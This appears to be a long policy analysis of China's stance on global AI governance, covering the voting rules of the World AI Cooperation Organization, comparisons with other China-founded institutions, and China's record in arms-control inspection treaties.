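While the foreign ministry was calling for a solution through the UN, Chinese officials were discussing AI with the United States during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. A few days later Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents.

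The White House and the Chinese State Council published separate accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", although the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the State Council calls it AI. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or requires a government to report one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* concludes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but reports analysts' view that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

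On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. China welcomed the talks, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the leaders had left both their competition over technology and Taiwan unresolved.

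China and the United States have agreed on one substantive limit on AI before. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check that either side complied. China can evidently accept a political commitment about a very sensitive use of AI, at least when it doesn't have to prove its compliance.

The bilateral talks can be consistent with China's preference for the UN, since the two governments can use a direct channel in an emergency and still negotiate general rules with everyone else. In negotiations on an AI agency, China might publicly defend the equality of all states but work out the most sensitive provisions with Washington first, as it usually did with sanctions on North Korea.

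### A voice for weaker states

Supporters of China's approach see it as a defence of countries that have little influence over AI. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable models, and most governments have no say in how they do it. Guterres raised this concern in Shanghai, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". China insists on equal participation, which would give these countries that seat, and prefers consensus, which would keep the strongest countries from outvoting them.

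China also offers practical help. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and other groups, and an AI-powered weather warning system for 30 countries. Open-source models may matter more than any of these. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes that they offer countries the prospect of controlling their own digital systems. He contrasts this with a US government order, since reversed, that made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its latest models. But he doubts how much independence countries gain, because they could come to depend on Chinese standards and hardware instead.

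Developing countries have not fully accepted the offer. Basu finds that they use some Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars, but many also value human rights safeguards and want to keep working with Europe and the United States. He wrote before WAICO was founded, but its 29 founding members are still a small minority of the UN's 193. China's respect for diversity also has limits. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model based on its own data and languages.

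### State control and rights

Critics think China's main aim is to protect governments, beginning with its own, from rules based on individual rights. Yaqiu Wang argues that China's AI proposals give governments almost all the authority and other groups little role. She notes that the 2025 plan covers personal privacy and data security but not freedom of expression or access to information. Basu believes that Beijing wants global rules to reflect the Communist Party's methods at home.

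Chinese law partly supports this criticism. Rules from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion of state power. Wang cites tests in which Chinese models, asked about subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, refused to answer, evaded the question or repeated official positions. She argues that other countries that build on these models may import the restrictions.

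Her examples of agreements that China did not join are less convincing. One is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, but only governments that had helped draft it could sign at that stage, and China had not. She also cites declarations on military AI from summits in 2024 and 2026, but the United States declined the 2026 declaration too. China did sign the declaration on AI risks at the 2023 British summit at Bletchley Park, which was neither a UN text nor a Chinese initiative. China therefore does not reject everything that others organise, at least when the result is not binding.

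Both interpretations suggest that China would ask for equal votes, consensus and respect for national law in an AI agency. They differ more on who could give evidence to the agency's inspectors. A government that wanted to protect weaker states could let independent researchers, charities or whistleblowers do so, while one that wanted to protect its own control would want the agency to hear only from governments.

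A sincere commitment to giving developing countries a voice would also require China to accept an inspection it opposed if most of them voted for it. China's 2012 veto of a resolution backing the Arab League's plan for Syria suggests that it would not always do so.

Political control also gives China a reason to resist inspections of the models themselves. An inspector who examined a model's training data and filters to look for dangerous capabilities could also learn what the government had told the company to censor. Counting chips in a data centre would reveal much less, so China might accept that kind of inspection more readily.

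## What voting rules does China choose when it founds an organisation?

China's statements on AI call for consensus but do not explain what should happen when governments cannot agree. But the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) lets two thirds of the members voting make a decision when consensus fails, and China cannot block it alone. Among the other organisations that China led in founding, only the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank gives it a veto that no other member has.

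### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the government was speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

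On 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech, 29 countries signed the Agreement in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam the next day. By November the ministry counted 38 founding members.

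China's legislature ratified the Agreement on 6 November, at a sitting that Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) describes. In the text Xinhua published, the decision is one sentence long and contains no reservation. This is unsurprising, since China proposed the agreement, but it means Beijing accepted the voting rule as it stood.

The Agreement takes effect after three ratifications. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify, according to Xinhua. The Agreement was therefore almost certainly not yet in force, and WAICO had signatories but no working Council.

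### What WAICO is for, and who pays

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has analysed the Agreement article by article. The Agreement has four purposes: to make AI that serves people available to all, to widen international cooperation, to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and to deal with AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI products and services with countries that can supply them, training officials and engineers, supporting open-source AI, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards.

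WAICO will have two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its chair "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", so China is not guaranteed the post. Magliveras notes that the Agreement does not define the chair's powers, presumably leaving them to the Council's rules of procedure. Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications.

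The Council can also admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The list of eligible observers does not include companies or individuals, although they may give WAICO money. This fits China's view that governments should make the rules for AI.

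WAICO will base members' dues on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. Under that agency's traditional scale, a country in the top class pays 50 units, one in the lowest ordinary class pays one, and the least developed countries pay half a unit. WAICO may also consider each member's level of development. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members paid an average of three, China would provide about 31 percent of the dues but have one of the 38 votes.

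WAICO can also raise money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort WAICO's purposes. China could therefore pay for much of the organisation's work without gaining any votes in return.

A member that leaves must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes. Most members' departure would have a limited effect, but if China left, WAICO would lose its host and probably its largest funder. Other members would therefore have a strong reason to compromise before outvoting China on anything it cared about.

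### How the Council would vote

The Council can meet only if at least two thirds of the members attend. It must first seek consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two thirds of the members present and voting vote for it.

Magliveras mentions no weighted votes, so each member presumably has one vote. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, find that treaties typically give each member state one vote, often implicitly. The figures below assume one vote per member.

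| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum votes | No votes that block it | Yes votes needed if everyone votes | No votes that block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras writes that any 13 of the 29 original signatories could carry a decision. But if only the minimum quorum of 20 members attends and all of them vote, a two-thirds majority takes 14 votes. If one of the 20 abstains, 13 votes are enough, because UN practice does not count abstaining members as "present and voting", and two thirds of 19 rounds up to 13. Further abstentions would lower the number again.

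His warning about the first months needs the same correction. With three members, two make a quorum, and both would have to vote yes unless one abstained, though he concludes that one vote in favour would be enough. He is still right to worry that WAICO could begin as an arrangement between two governments.

China could block a decision alone only if fewer than three members voted, because two votes out of three make a two-thirds majority. That would happen only in the unusual case of a three-member WAICO with one member absent or abstaining. With 38 members all voting, China would need twelve others to vote against the proposal with it. The same thirteen could also prevent a meeting by staying away, since that would leave only 25 members and the quorum is 26.

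China's formal influence would be greatest at the start. If only three countries had ratified when the Council first met, China and one partner could adopt the rules of procedure, the scale of dues and the financial regulations over the third member's objection. Later members could change these rules only if two thirds of those voting agreed.

The search for consensus also gives an objecting member some power. Someone has to decide when members have exhausted every effort to reach it, and the articles Magliveras describes set no deadline. A chair who wanted to avoid confronting the host country could keep negotiations going for months. The Security Council's 1948 dispute over what counted as procedural showed how much can depend on such a preliminary question.

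The World Trade Organization (WTO), which China joined in 2001, has similar rules. South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains that WTO members decide by consensus and may vote if they cannot reach it. They hardly ever vote. WAICO's members could do the same, which would give every member, including China, a veto in practice. But the possibility of a vote could still make China more willing to compromise, especially if it expected to lose.

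### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016. It lends money for projects such as railways, power grids and water systems. Members' votes depend mainly on how much capital they have subscribed, though each member also receives some votes regardless of its size. China has subscribed almost 30 billion dollars and has just over 26 percent of the votes.

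The bank makes most decisions, including those on loans, by a simple majority of votes, and China cannot block these alone. The most important decisions need a "super majority" of two thirds of the members, holding at least three quarters of the votes. China holds more than a quarter of the votes, so it can veto any of these decisions, which include electing the president, raising the bank's capital, suspending a member, changing the size of the board of directors and amending most provisions of the founding treaty.

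Chinese officials were reluctant to call this a veto. In March 2015, while European governments were deciding whether to join, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese negotiators had offered to forgo one. When the members signed the treaty that June, China's vice finance minister, Shi Yaobin, said China had not deliberately sought a veto. He said China's voting share followed from rules that all the members had agreed on, and that it would shrink as more countries joined.

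The bank has since grown from 57 founding members to more than 100, and China still has its veto. Members have subscribed to about $97 billion of the $100 billion in authorised capital. Even if other countries took all the remaining shares, China would keep roughly 25.5 percent of the votes, enough to retain its veto. Diluting its share further would require a capital increase, which China can block, so China can decide whether it loses its veto.

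### The New Development Bank

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank in 2014. China's economy was larger than those of the other four combined, but each founder subscribed 10 billion dollars and received an equal vote. India had argued for equal shares. The bank's headquarters went to Shanghai, and its first president was Indian.

New members have reduced each founder's share to about 18 percent. The founding treaty requires the five founders to keep at least 55 percent of the votes between them and limits each later member to 7 percent. Admitting members, increasing the capital or amending the treaty requires two thirds of all votes and the support of four of the five founders.

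Blocking these decisions takes any two founders, so China cannot do it alone. China and Russia, which are often partners in the Security Council, could do it together. Their combined share of about 36 percent would also defeat an ordinary two-thirds vote.

China put up 10 billion dollars for the New Development Bank without getting a veto, so it does not always insist on one when its own money is at stake. Differences in membership partly explain why China has a veto in the AIIB but not in the New Development Bank. India and Russia were unlikely to join a small group in which China alone could block major decisions, whereas most AIIB members joined with small stakes and had little power to change the terms.

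### Mediation and regional security

The International Organization for Mediation helps governments and companies settle disputes by agreement. Thirty-three states signed its convention in Hong Kong in May 2025. The convention, which also needed only three ratifications, took effect about three months later. The organisation is based in Hong Kong, and each member has a representative on its Governing Council.

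Members of this body have little reason to fear being outvoted, because a mediator cannot impose a settlement. A dispute goes to mediation only if the parties consent, and they can reject whatever the mediator suggests. China can therefore keep any of its own disputes out of the organisation without a veto in the Council.

China chose differently in 2001, when it founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation with Russia and four Central Asian states to cooperate on border security and terrorism. Under the organisation's charter, a decision passes if no member objects. The only exceptions are suspension and expulsion, on which the member concerned has no vote. China can therefore veto almost any decision, as can each of the other nine members. In June 2025 India blocked a joint statement by the defence ministers in a dispute over how the text treated terrorism.

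| Organisation | Seat | China's share of votes | Who can block the largest decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Shanghai | One vote in 38 | More than a third of those voting |
| AIIB | Beijing | Just over 26 percent | China alone, or a coalition |
| New Development Bank | Shanghai | About 18 percent | Any two founders |
| International Organization for Mediation | Hong Kong | Same as other members | Either party can refuse mediation |
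| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | Beijing | One vote in ten | Any member |

China has no standard voting rule for the organisations it founds. It accepted weighted votes in one bank, equal votes among the founders in another, and unanimity in a security organisation. All five organisations are headquartered in China, so China has demanded to be the host more consistently than it has demanded any kind of veto.

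### Is there anything in WAICO to block?

The simplest explanation for the missing veto is that WAICO cannot do much to China. None of the functions Magliveras lists involves inspecting a company, punishing a government or banning a model. In its July report on the organisation's plans, Xinhua calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation and says that joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That wording allows some constraints, but the promise was clearly meant to reassure governments that WAICO would not regulate them.

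States made the same trade when they gave up their vetoes in the technical unions of the nineteenth century. Forethought notes that technical experts often ran these unions and accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did. The unions included the postal union, whose dues scale WAICO has borrowed.

Standards are the main difficulty for this explanation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. If it could do that by a two-thirds vote, China could be bound by rules it had opposed.

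That goes well beyond the functions he describes, which are aligning national rules and building agreement. A government can usually ignore a standard it has not promised to follow. China also has less to fear from common standards than most members do, because its companies make many of the AI products those members will use.

The comparison with the AIIB suggests that China wants a veto when an organisation's decisions could put its property or security at risk. Neither the bank nor WAICO can inspect or punish China, but the bank's members could raise its capital, choose its president or rewrite its treaty, all of which would affect a very large Chinese investment. WAICO puts less of China's property and security at risk. China's lack of a veto there is therefore reasonable evidence that it can accept majority decisions on training, cooperation and voluntary standards, but little evidence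 of how it would want members to vote on inspections.

### Headquarters, money and staff

China may also expect to get what it wants from WAICO without voting. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* quotes officials as saying that Shanghai has "a first-mover advantage in AI" and could gather expertise and resources from around the world. A host country can also shape an organisation less visibly, because foreign delegates need its visas, local staff are easiest to hire, and its officials can attend every informal meeting.

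Host governments have used such powers elsewhere. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. WAICO's members would find it harder to move away from Shanghai if China also paid most of the organisation's costs.

Much of what WAICO can offer will come from China. Xi has promised training places and AI cooperation centres, and poorer members will want both. Caixin Global reports that Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, so some of its work may happen outside China.

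*China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, contains two versions of this argument. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 thinks that training officials, setting technical standards and building networks gradually determine what countries regard as good practice. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese models and infrastructure than through documents. She adds that little is known about WAICO's funding, and that the organisation so far mostly seems to group together projects China was already running with individual countries.

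The evidence on staffing from China's other organisations is mixed. Both presidents of the AIIB have been Chinese, and the first head of the mediation organisation, Teresa Cheng, is a former justice secretary of Hong Kong. But the New Development Bank has had only Indian and Brazilian presidents. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC described it. If its first head and the main officials below are Chinese, that would suggest Beijing had focused on running the Secretariat instead of controlling the Council.

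In June 2023 Bob Pickard, the AIIB's Canadian head of communications, resigned and accused Communist Party members of dominating the bank from within. Canada suspended its dealings with the bank. The AIIB denied the charge, and its own review found no evidence for it. The bank has acted against some of China's apparent political preferences. India, a rival of China, has been its largest borrower, and in March 2022 the bank suspended business with Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. But the bank borrows on international markets, and lending to Russia could have damaged its credit.

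WAICO will not need a credit rating, so it may have less protection against its host's influence than the AIIB has. This plausibly explains how China could manage without a veto, but not why it gave one up. China could have asked for both a veto and the headquarters, as it did in effect at the AIIB.

### Can China count on the members?

China may have been relaxed about the voting rules because it expected to win votes. SESEC's list of the first 37 members has 16 countries in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The United States, Japan, India and every member of the European Union are absent. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's land and people, though ordinary population figures put their share of people closer to two fifths.

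None of the 37 countries has diplomatic relations with Taiwan. For now, this removes the one subject on which China has repeatedly cast a veto alone, but a country that recognises Taiwan could still apply to join.

China could probably block most proposals it strongly opposed. Nine members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, including China, have signed the Agreement. If all nine voted together, they would need only four more votes to reach the thirteen needed to block a proposal, and Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar and Cuba are all close to Beijing. Such a coalition could plausibly form against a proposal to restrict open-source models or to examine how governments censor AI systems.

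Passing a proposal would be harder. If all 38 members voted, China would need 26 votes. SESEC's list includes 13 African countries, which could block the proposal by all voting against it, since the remaining members, including China, have only 25 votes.

These governments do not always vote with China, so it cannot rely on them for a majority. Pakistan, South Africa and Togo supported the Syria draft that China vetoed in February 2012. Indonesia, South Africa and Viet Nam supported both drafts on aid to Syria that China vetoed in July 2020, and Brazil and Kenya voted for the sanctions on North Korea that it blocked in 2022. Viet Nam, Malaysia and Brunei also have claims in the South China Sea that compete with China's. Members may, however, agree more easily about access to AI than about war.

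Blablová thinks the membership could also serve as "a standing constituency" for China's positions at the UN. Equal votes help with that because they make WAICO more attractive to join. A Chinese veto would have made it easy for critics to argue that the organisation belonged to Beijing, and it would have been hard to reconcile with years of Chinese speeches about equality between states. By leaving the veto out, China probably gained more from the extra signatures than it lost in control.

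The lack of powers is the strongest of the three explanations because it applies regardless of who joins or who runs the Secretariat. China also has influence through money and staff and can usually find twelve allies among the members, which further reduced the risk of its choice. All three explanations would matter less in an agency that included the United States and its allies, was based outside China and could send inspectors to Chinese data centres.

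## What has China accepted in weapons inspection treaties?

China belongs to three organisations set up to check on chemical weapons, nuclear material and nuclear tests, and it has no veto in any of them. It has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country. But it has resisted rules that would let a narrow majority order an inspection or let another government's intelligence justify one. The negotiations over the treaties behind these organisations determined what foreigners could see in China itself, so they are a closer precedent for an AI agency with inspectors than China's Security Council votes.

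### Red lights and green lights

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. A member that suspects another of violating it can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country. The demand goes to the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. According to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, a summary from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of all Council members, or 31, who must consider the demand frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This is a red-light rule, meaning that the inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it.

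The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a green-light rule, under which at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council would have to approve each inspection before it could start. They would have 96 hours to decide.

Johnson (2009) notes in *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban negotiations, that these names confused some observers because the red-light rule is the less strict one. A Council member that abstains or misses the vote helps an inspection go ahead under a red-light rule but helps prevent it under a green-light rule.

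If the United States demanded a chemical weapons inspection in China while both countries sat on the Convention's Executive Council, China would need 31 of the other 39 members to vote against it, because neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Western countries hold ten seats, including the American one. If the other nine Western members abstained, China could get at most 30 votes and the inspection would go ahead. Under the test ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 votes in favour, so China could avoid it if 22 members voted no, abstained or were absent.

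### What China wanted in the chemical weapons talks

Governments negotiated the Convention at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked forum in Geneva, and challenge inspections were among the last subjects they settled. In the conference's *Final Record of the 614th Plenary Meeting* (1992), the Chinese delegate Hu Xiaodi lists these inspections among the major issues still unresolved that February.

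In June 1992 China and eleven other developing countries submitted a joint paper on the article that covers these inspections. Three weeks later the chairman of the talks wrote in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that "one group" wanted an inspection to go ahead only if two thirds of the Council approved it. He did not name the group, but China probably belonged to it, since it had just signed the joint paper and later asked for the same majority in the test ban talks. If so, China wanted inspections to require the Council's approval but accepted a treaty that lets them go ahead unless the Council votes to stop them.

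The delegations also disagreed about how much warning a government should get. Some wanted only a few hours, others 72 or 144, and one proposal was for six months. The chairman's compromise gave a government up to 120 hours to prepare if it had reasons unrelated to chemical weapons for delaying access. It also let the government refuse an observer from the country that had accused it.

China doesn't seem to have led the opposition to the treaty's challenge inspections. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists the ambassadors of Pakistan and France as the main advocates on that article. It lists China's ambassador, Hou Zhitong, as a main advocate on abandoned chemical weapons, opposite Japan's ambassador. Japan had left large numbers of chemical shells in China in 1945, and the treaty required countries that had abandoned such weapons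 to pay for destroying them. So the treaty that exposed China to challenge inspections also gave it something it badly wanted.

China remained uneasy about challenge inspections. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that states should not abuse them or use them to harm security interests unrelated to chemical weapons. No government has ever demanded a challenge inspection, even over the chemical attacks in Syria. China has accepted the rule, but its acceptance is untested because it has never had to admit inspectors it wanted to keep out.

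### What managed access lets a government hide

China could accept challenge inspections more easily because the Convention allows managed access, which lets the inspected government protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The government can remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter instead of all of them. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying.

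Britain proposed managed access for the Convention, and the test ban treaty also includes a version of it. Israel and Russia pressed hard for such protections in the test ban talks, and the United States accepted them as an exception to full access. A request for managed access therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a government is trying to cheat or is unusually secretive.

These methods would work less well for AI. An inspector looking for nerve agent loses little when factory staff log off their computers, since a chemical sample can still show what the factory makes. An inspector checking how a company trained a model might learn almost nothing from computers she isn't allowed to use. Managed access would suit an agency that counted chips or measured electricity better than one that examined models.

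### Seven hundred inspections

Most chemical weapons inspections are routine visits to sites that a government has declared, and they don't require an accusation or a vote. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by China's State Council Information Office, reports that China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants. It also reports that China had declared more industrial plants than any other member.

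Inspections have become more frequent. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 260 by June 2011, or about 18 a year since the Convention took effect. Based on the later total, the average after that was about 33 a year. The increase probably reflects the growth of China's chemical industry, now the largest in the world, more than any change in China's attitude, because countries with more declared plants generally receive more inspections.

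The treaty limits these inspections. At the ordinary plants that make up most of the industry, the government gets five days' notice and inspectors normally stay no more than a day. A country can receive at most 20 inspections a year across the two categories of plant that the treaty treats as least dangerous. Staying outside the Convention would also have been costly for China, because members may not trade some chemicals with non-members.

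The other 193 inspections were not at civilian plants. Some were at sites where Japan had abandoned chemical weapons, and inspecting those sites serves China's interests. In its 2025 white paper, China asks the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, to strengthen verification of how Japan destroys the weapons.

China wants to change the routine inspection system. It submitted a position paper on industrial inspections in 2023, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in October 2025 that it was working to make inspections more "efficient, balanced and sustainable". As the most inspected country, China may want to spread the burden more evenly. But it has not tried to end the inspections. This is good evidence that it can accept frequent foreign visits to commercial sites when the treaty defines what inspectors may look for and how long they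 may stay.

### Thirty votes out of fifty-one

China had more bargaining power in the test ban talks of 1994 to 1996 because it was one of the five recognised nuclear powers, it was still testing, and a treaty without it would have been worth much less. The negotiators agreed fairly easily on a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions, but fought over what should happen when the sensors picked up something suspicious.

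China wanted inspections to be rare and slow to start. As Johnson describes its position, the two governments would first have to consult for up to three days, and considering and preparing the inspection could take another three weeks. Inspectors would then have up to 15 days on site, followed if necessary by a second phase of up to 30. Two thirds of the Executive Council, or 34 members, would have to approve each phase.

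In May 1996 the Dutch chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a green-light rule under which an inspection would need a simple majority of 26 votes. The American delegation said it could accept this, but China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said China could not. He pointed out that the draft required a simple majority for procedural matters and a larger one for substantive ones, and argued that sending inspectors into a country was plainly substantive. When Ramaker kept the simple majority in his June text, Sha said China would be unable to sign.

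Sha then insisted on negotiating directly with the United States. He came down from two thirds to three fifths, after checking that Britain, France and Russia would agree. The Americans gave way because they didn't want China to walk out as India was doing. The final requirement of 30 votes was halfway between the 26 in the draft and the 34 that China had first demanded. It was the only substantive change to the June text.

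The extra four votes mattered to China because it feared the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council. North America and Western Europe have ten seats, and Eastern Europe has seven. If all seventeen voted for an inspection, they would need nine more votes to reach 26 but thirteen to reach 30. China did not get the right to block an inspection alone, and it does not seem to have asked for it.

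China lost most of the argument about speed. The treaty encourages governments to consult before they request an inspection but doesn't require it, and inspectors must reach the site within about a week of the request. The Council must approve an inspection before it starts, but the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to stop it. China had wanted a fresh vote before the second phase. Inspectors need the Council's approval again only to drill or to stay beyond 60 days, up to a maximum of 130.

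### Whose evidence?

China objected even more firmly to "national technical means", the satellites, sensors and other equipment a government uses to gather its own intelligence. The United States wanted to be able to request an inspection based on any information it had, while China wanted requests to be based only on data from the treaty's own sensor network. Its delegation complained that intelligence from national sources was "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and Sha accused those who relied on it of acting as a "world police".

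China said it had already suffered from false American intelligence. It was probably referring to the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none.

China proposed that the treaty organisation have its own satellites, paid for by the members, and about 60 sensors to detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, so it was not objecting to surveillance as such. Only Pakistan supported the satellites. Most governments thought they would cost too much, and experts worried that lightning would set off the pulse sensors. China eventually dropped the idea. It may have made the proposal partly to slow the talks, but the proposal fitted its complaint that a few rich countries would otherwise control the evidence.

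Other governments proposed compromises. France would have given national intelligence less weight than data from the treaty's sensors. Iran proposed a red-light rule, under which the first phase of an inspection would go ahead unless three quarters of the Council voted to stop it, as long as the request relied only on the treaty's sensors. A government that fears biased evidence might therefore accept a voting rule that makes inspections easier to start if it trusts the source of the evidence.

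The final treaty was closer to the American position. A state can base an inspection request on national technical means alone, provided it obtained the information in a way "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Negotiators understood this to exclude spying. China also got a statement from Ramaker that verification would respect sovereignty and rely on objective information, and the treaty allows penalties for frivolous or abusive requests. These protections are weaker than the ban China had demanded, but it signed after winning the higher vote threshold for approving inspections.

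The same dispute could easily arise over AI. American agencies and companies can track chip exports and photograph data centres from space, and Washington would want to use what they found. China would have more reason to trust evidence collected by an international staff, especially one that included Chinese experts.

### A signature without ratification

China signed the test ban treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature and less than two months after China's last nuclear test. China has not ratified the treaty, which cannot take effect until China and 43 other named countries ratify it.

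China had helped write that condition. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, Stanford University's summary of a Chinese specialist's account, says China held out on two issues late in the talks, the abuse of inspections and the requirement that every country capable of nuclear testing, including India, Israel and Pakistan, join before the treaty took effect. The requirement protected China from accepting limits that its neighbour India could ignore. It also gave each of the 44 countries a veto over the whole treaty, which is a stronger blocking right than China has in any vote on an inspection.

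Chinese officials deny that they are blocking the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In about 2013 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the legislature was considering the treaty and that China would never be the obstacle to its taking effect. A Chinese negotiator writing in China Daily (2014) blamed the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Two decades after the talks, both countries had signed but not ratified it, according to ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections. Egypt, Iran and Israel are in the same position, India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China could ratify without waiting for the United States and has chosen not to, though its ratification alone would not bring the treaty into force.

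China cooperates with the treaty's monitoring network even though the treaty has not yet taken effect. The organisation preparing for the treaty certified six Chinese stations between December 2016 and August 2025, and two more, in Xi'an and Shanghai, began certification in October 2025, according to Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper. China also gave equipment for a practice inspection in 2014. But no one can demand an inspection in China under the treaty until it takes effect.

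### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including China, have no such duty, and each has made a voluntary agreement with the agency instead. Under China's agreement, which took effect in 1989, China gives the agency a list of civilian facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. China can remove facilities from the list.

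China's additional protocol, an agreement to give the IAEA more information, took effect on 28 March 2002, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013). China was the first of the five nuclear powers to bring one into force. Its protocol mainly requires it to report nuclear exports to, and cooperation with, countries that have no nuclear weapons. These reports help the agency find secret programmes elsewhere, but the protocol gives inspectors little new access within China.

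None of these arrangements lets the IAEA inspect a Chinese nuclear weapon or the factories that make one. In the 2025 white paper, the government says each country should decide how open to be about its arsenal, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. The government also supports technical work on verifying nuclear disarmament, but its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted any expert group on the subject to work by consensus. If China came to regard its most advanced AI as a military asset, these nuclear rules would be a better guide to its position than the hundreds of visits to chemical plants.

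China has a seat on the IAEA's Board of Governors and regularly loses votes there. Between June 2020 and November 2025 the Board passed seven resolutions criticising Iran or demanding its cooperation, and China and Russia voted against all of them. The June 2022 resolution passed by 30 votes to 2, with three abstentions. In June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with eleven abstentions, that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Burkina Faso joined China and Russia in voting against that resolution. Many governments had become reluctant to support the resolutions, but hardly any joined China in opposing them.

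China had earlier voted on the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, in February 2006, and had supported critical resolutions in 2009 and 2011. The Board's rules were the same throughout, so China's later votes in Iran's defence reflect a change in its policy towards Iran or the West rather than a fixed objection to findings of violation. China has also stayed in the agency despite losing those votes, though being outvoted about another country is easier to accept than being outvoted about one's own.

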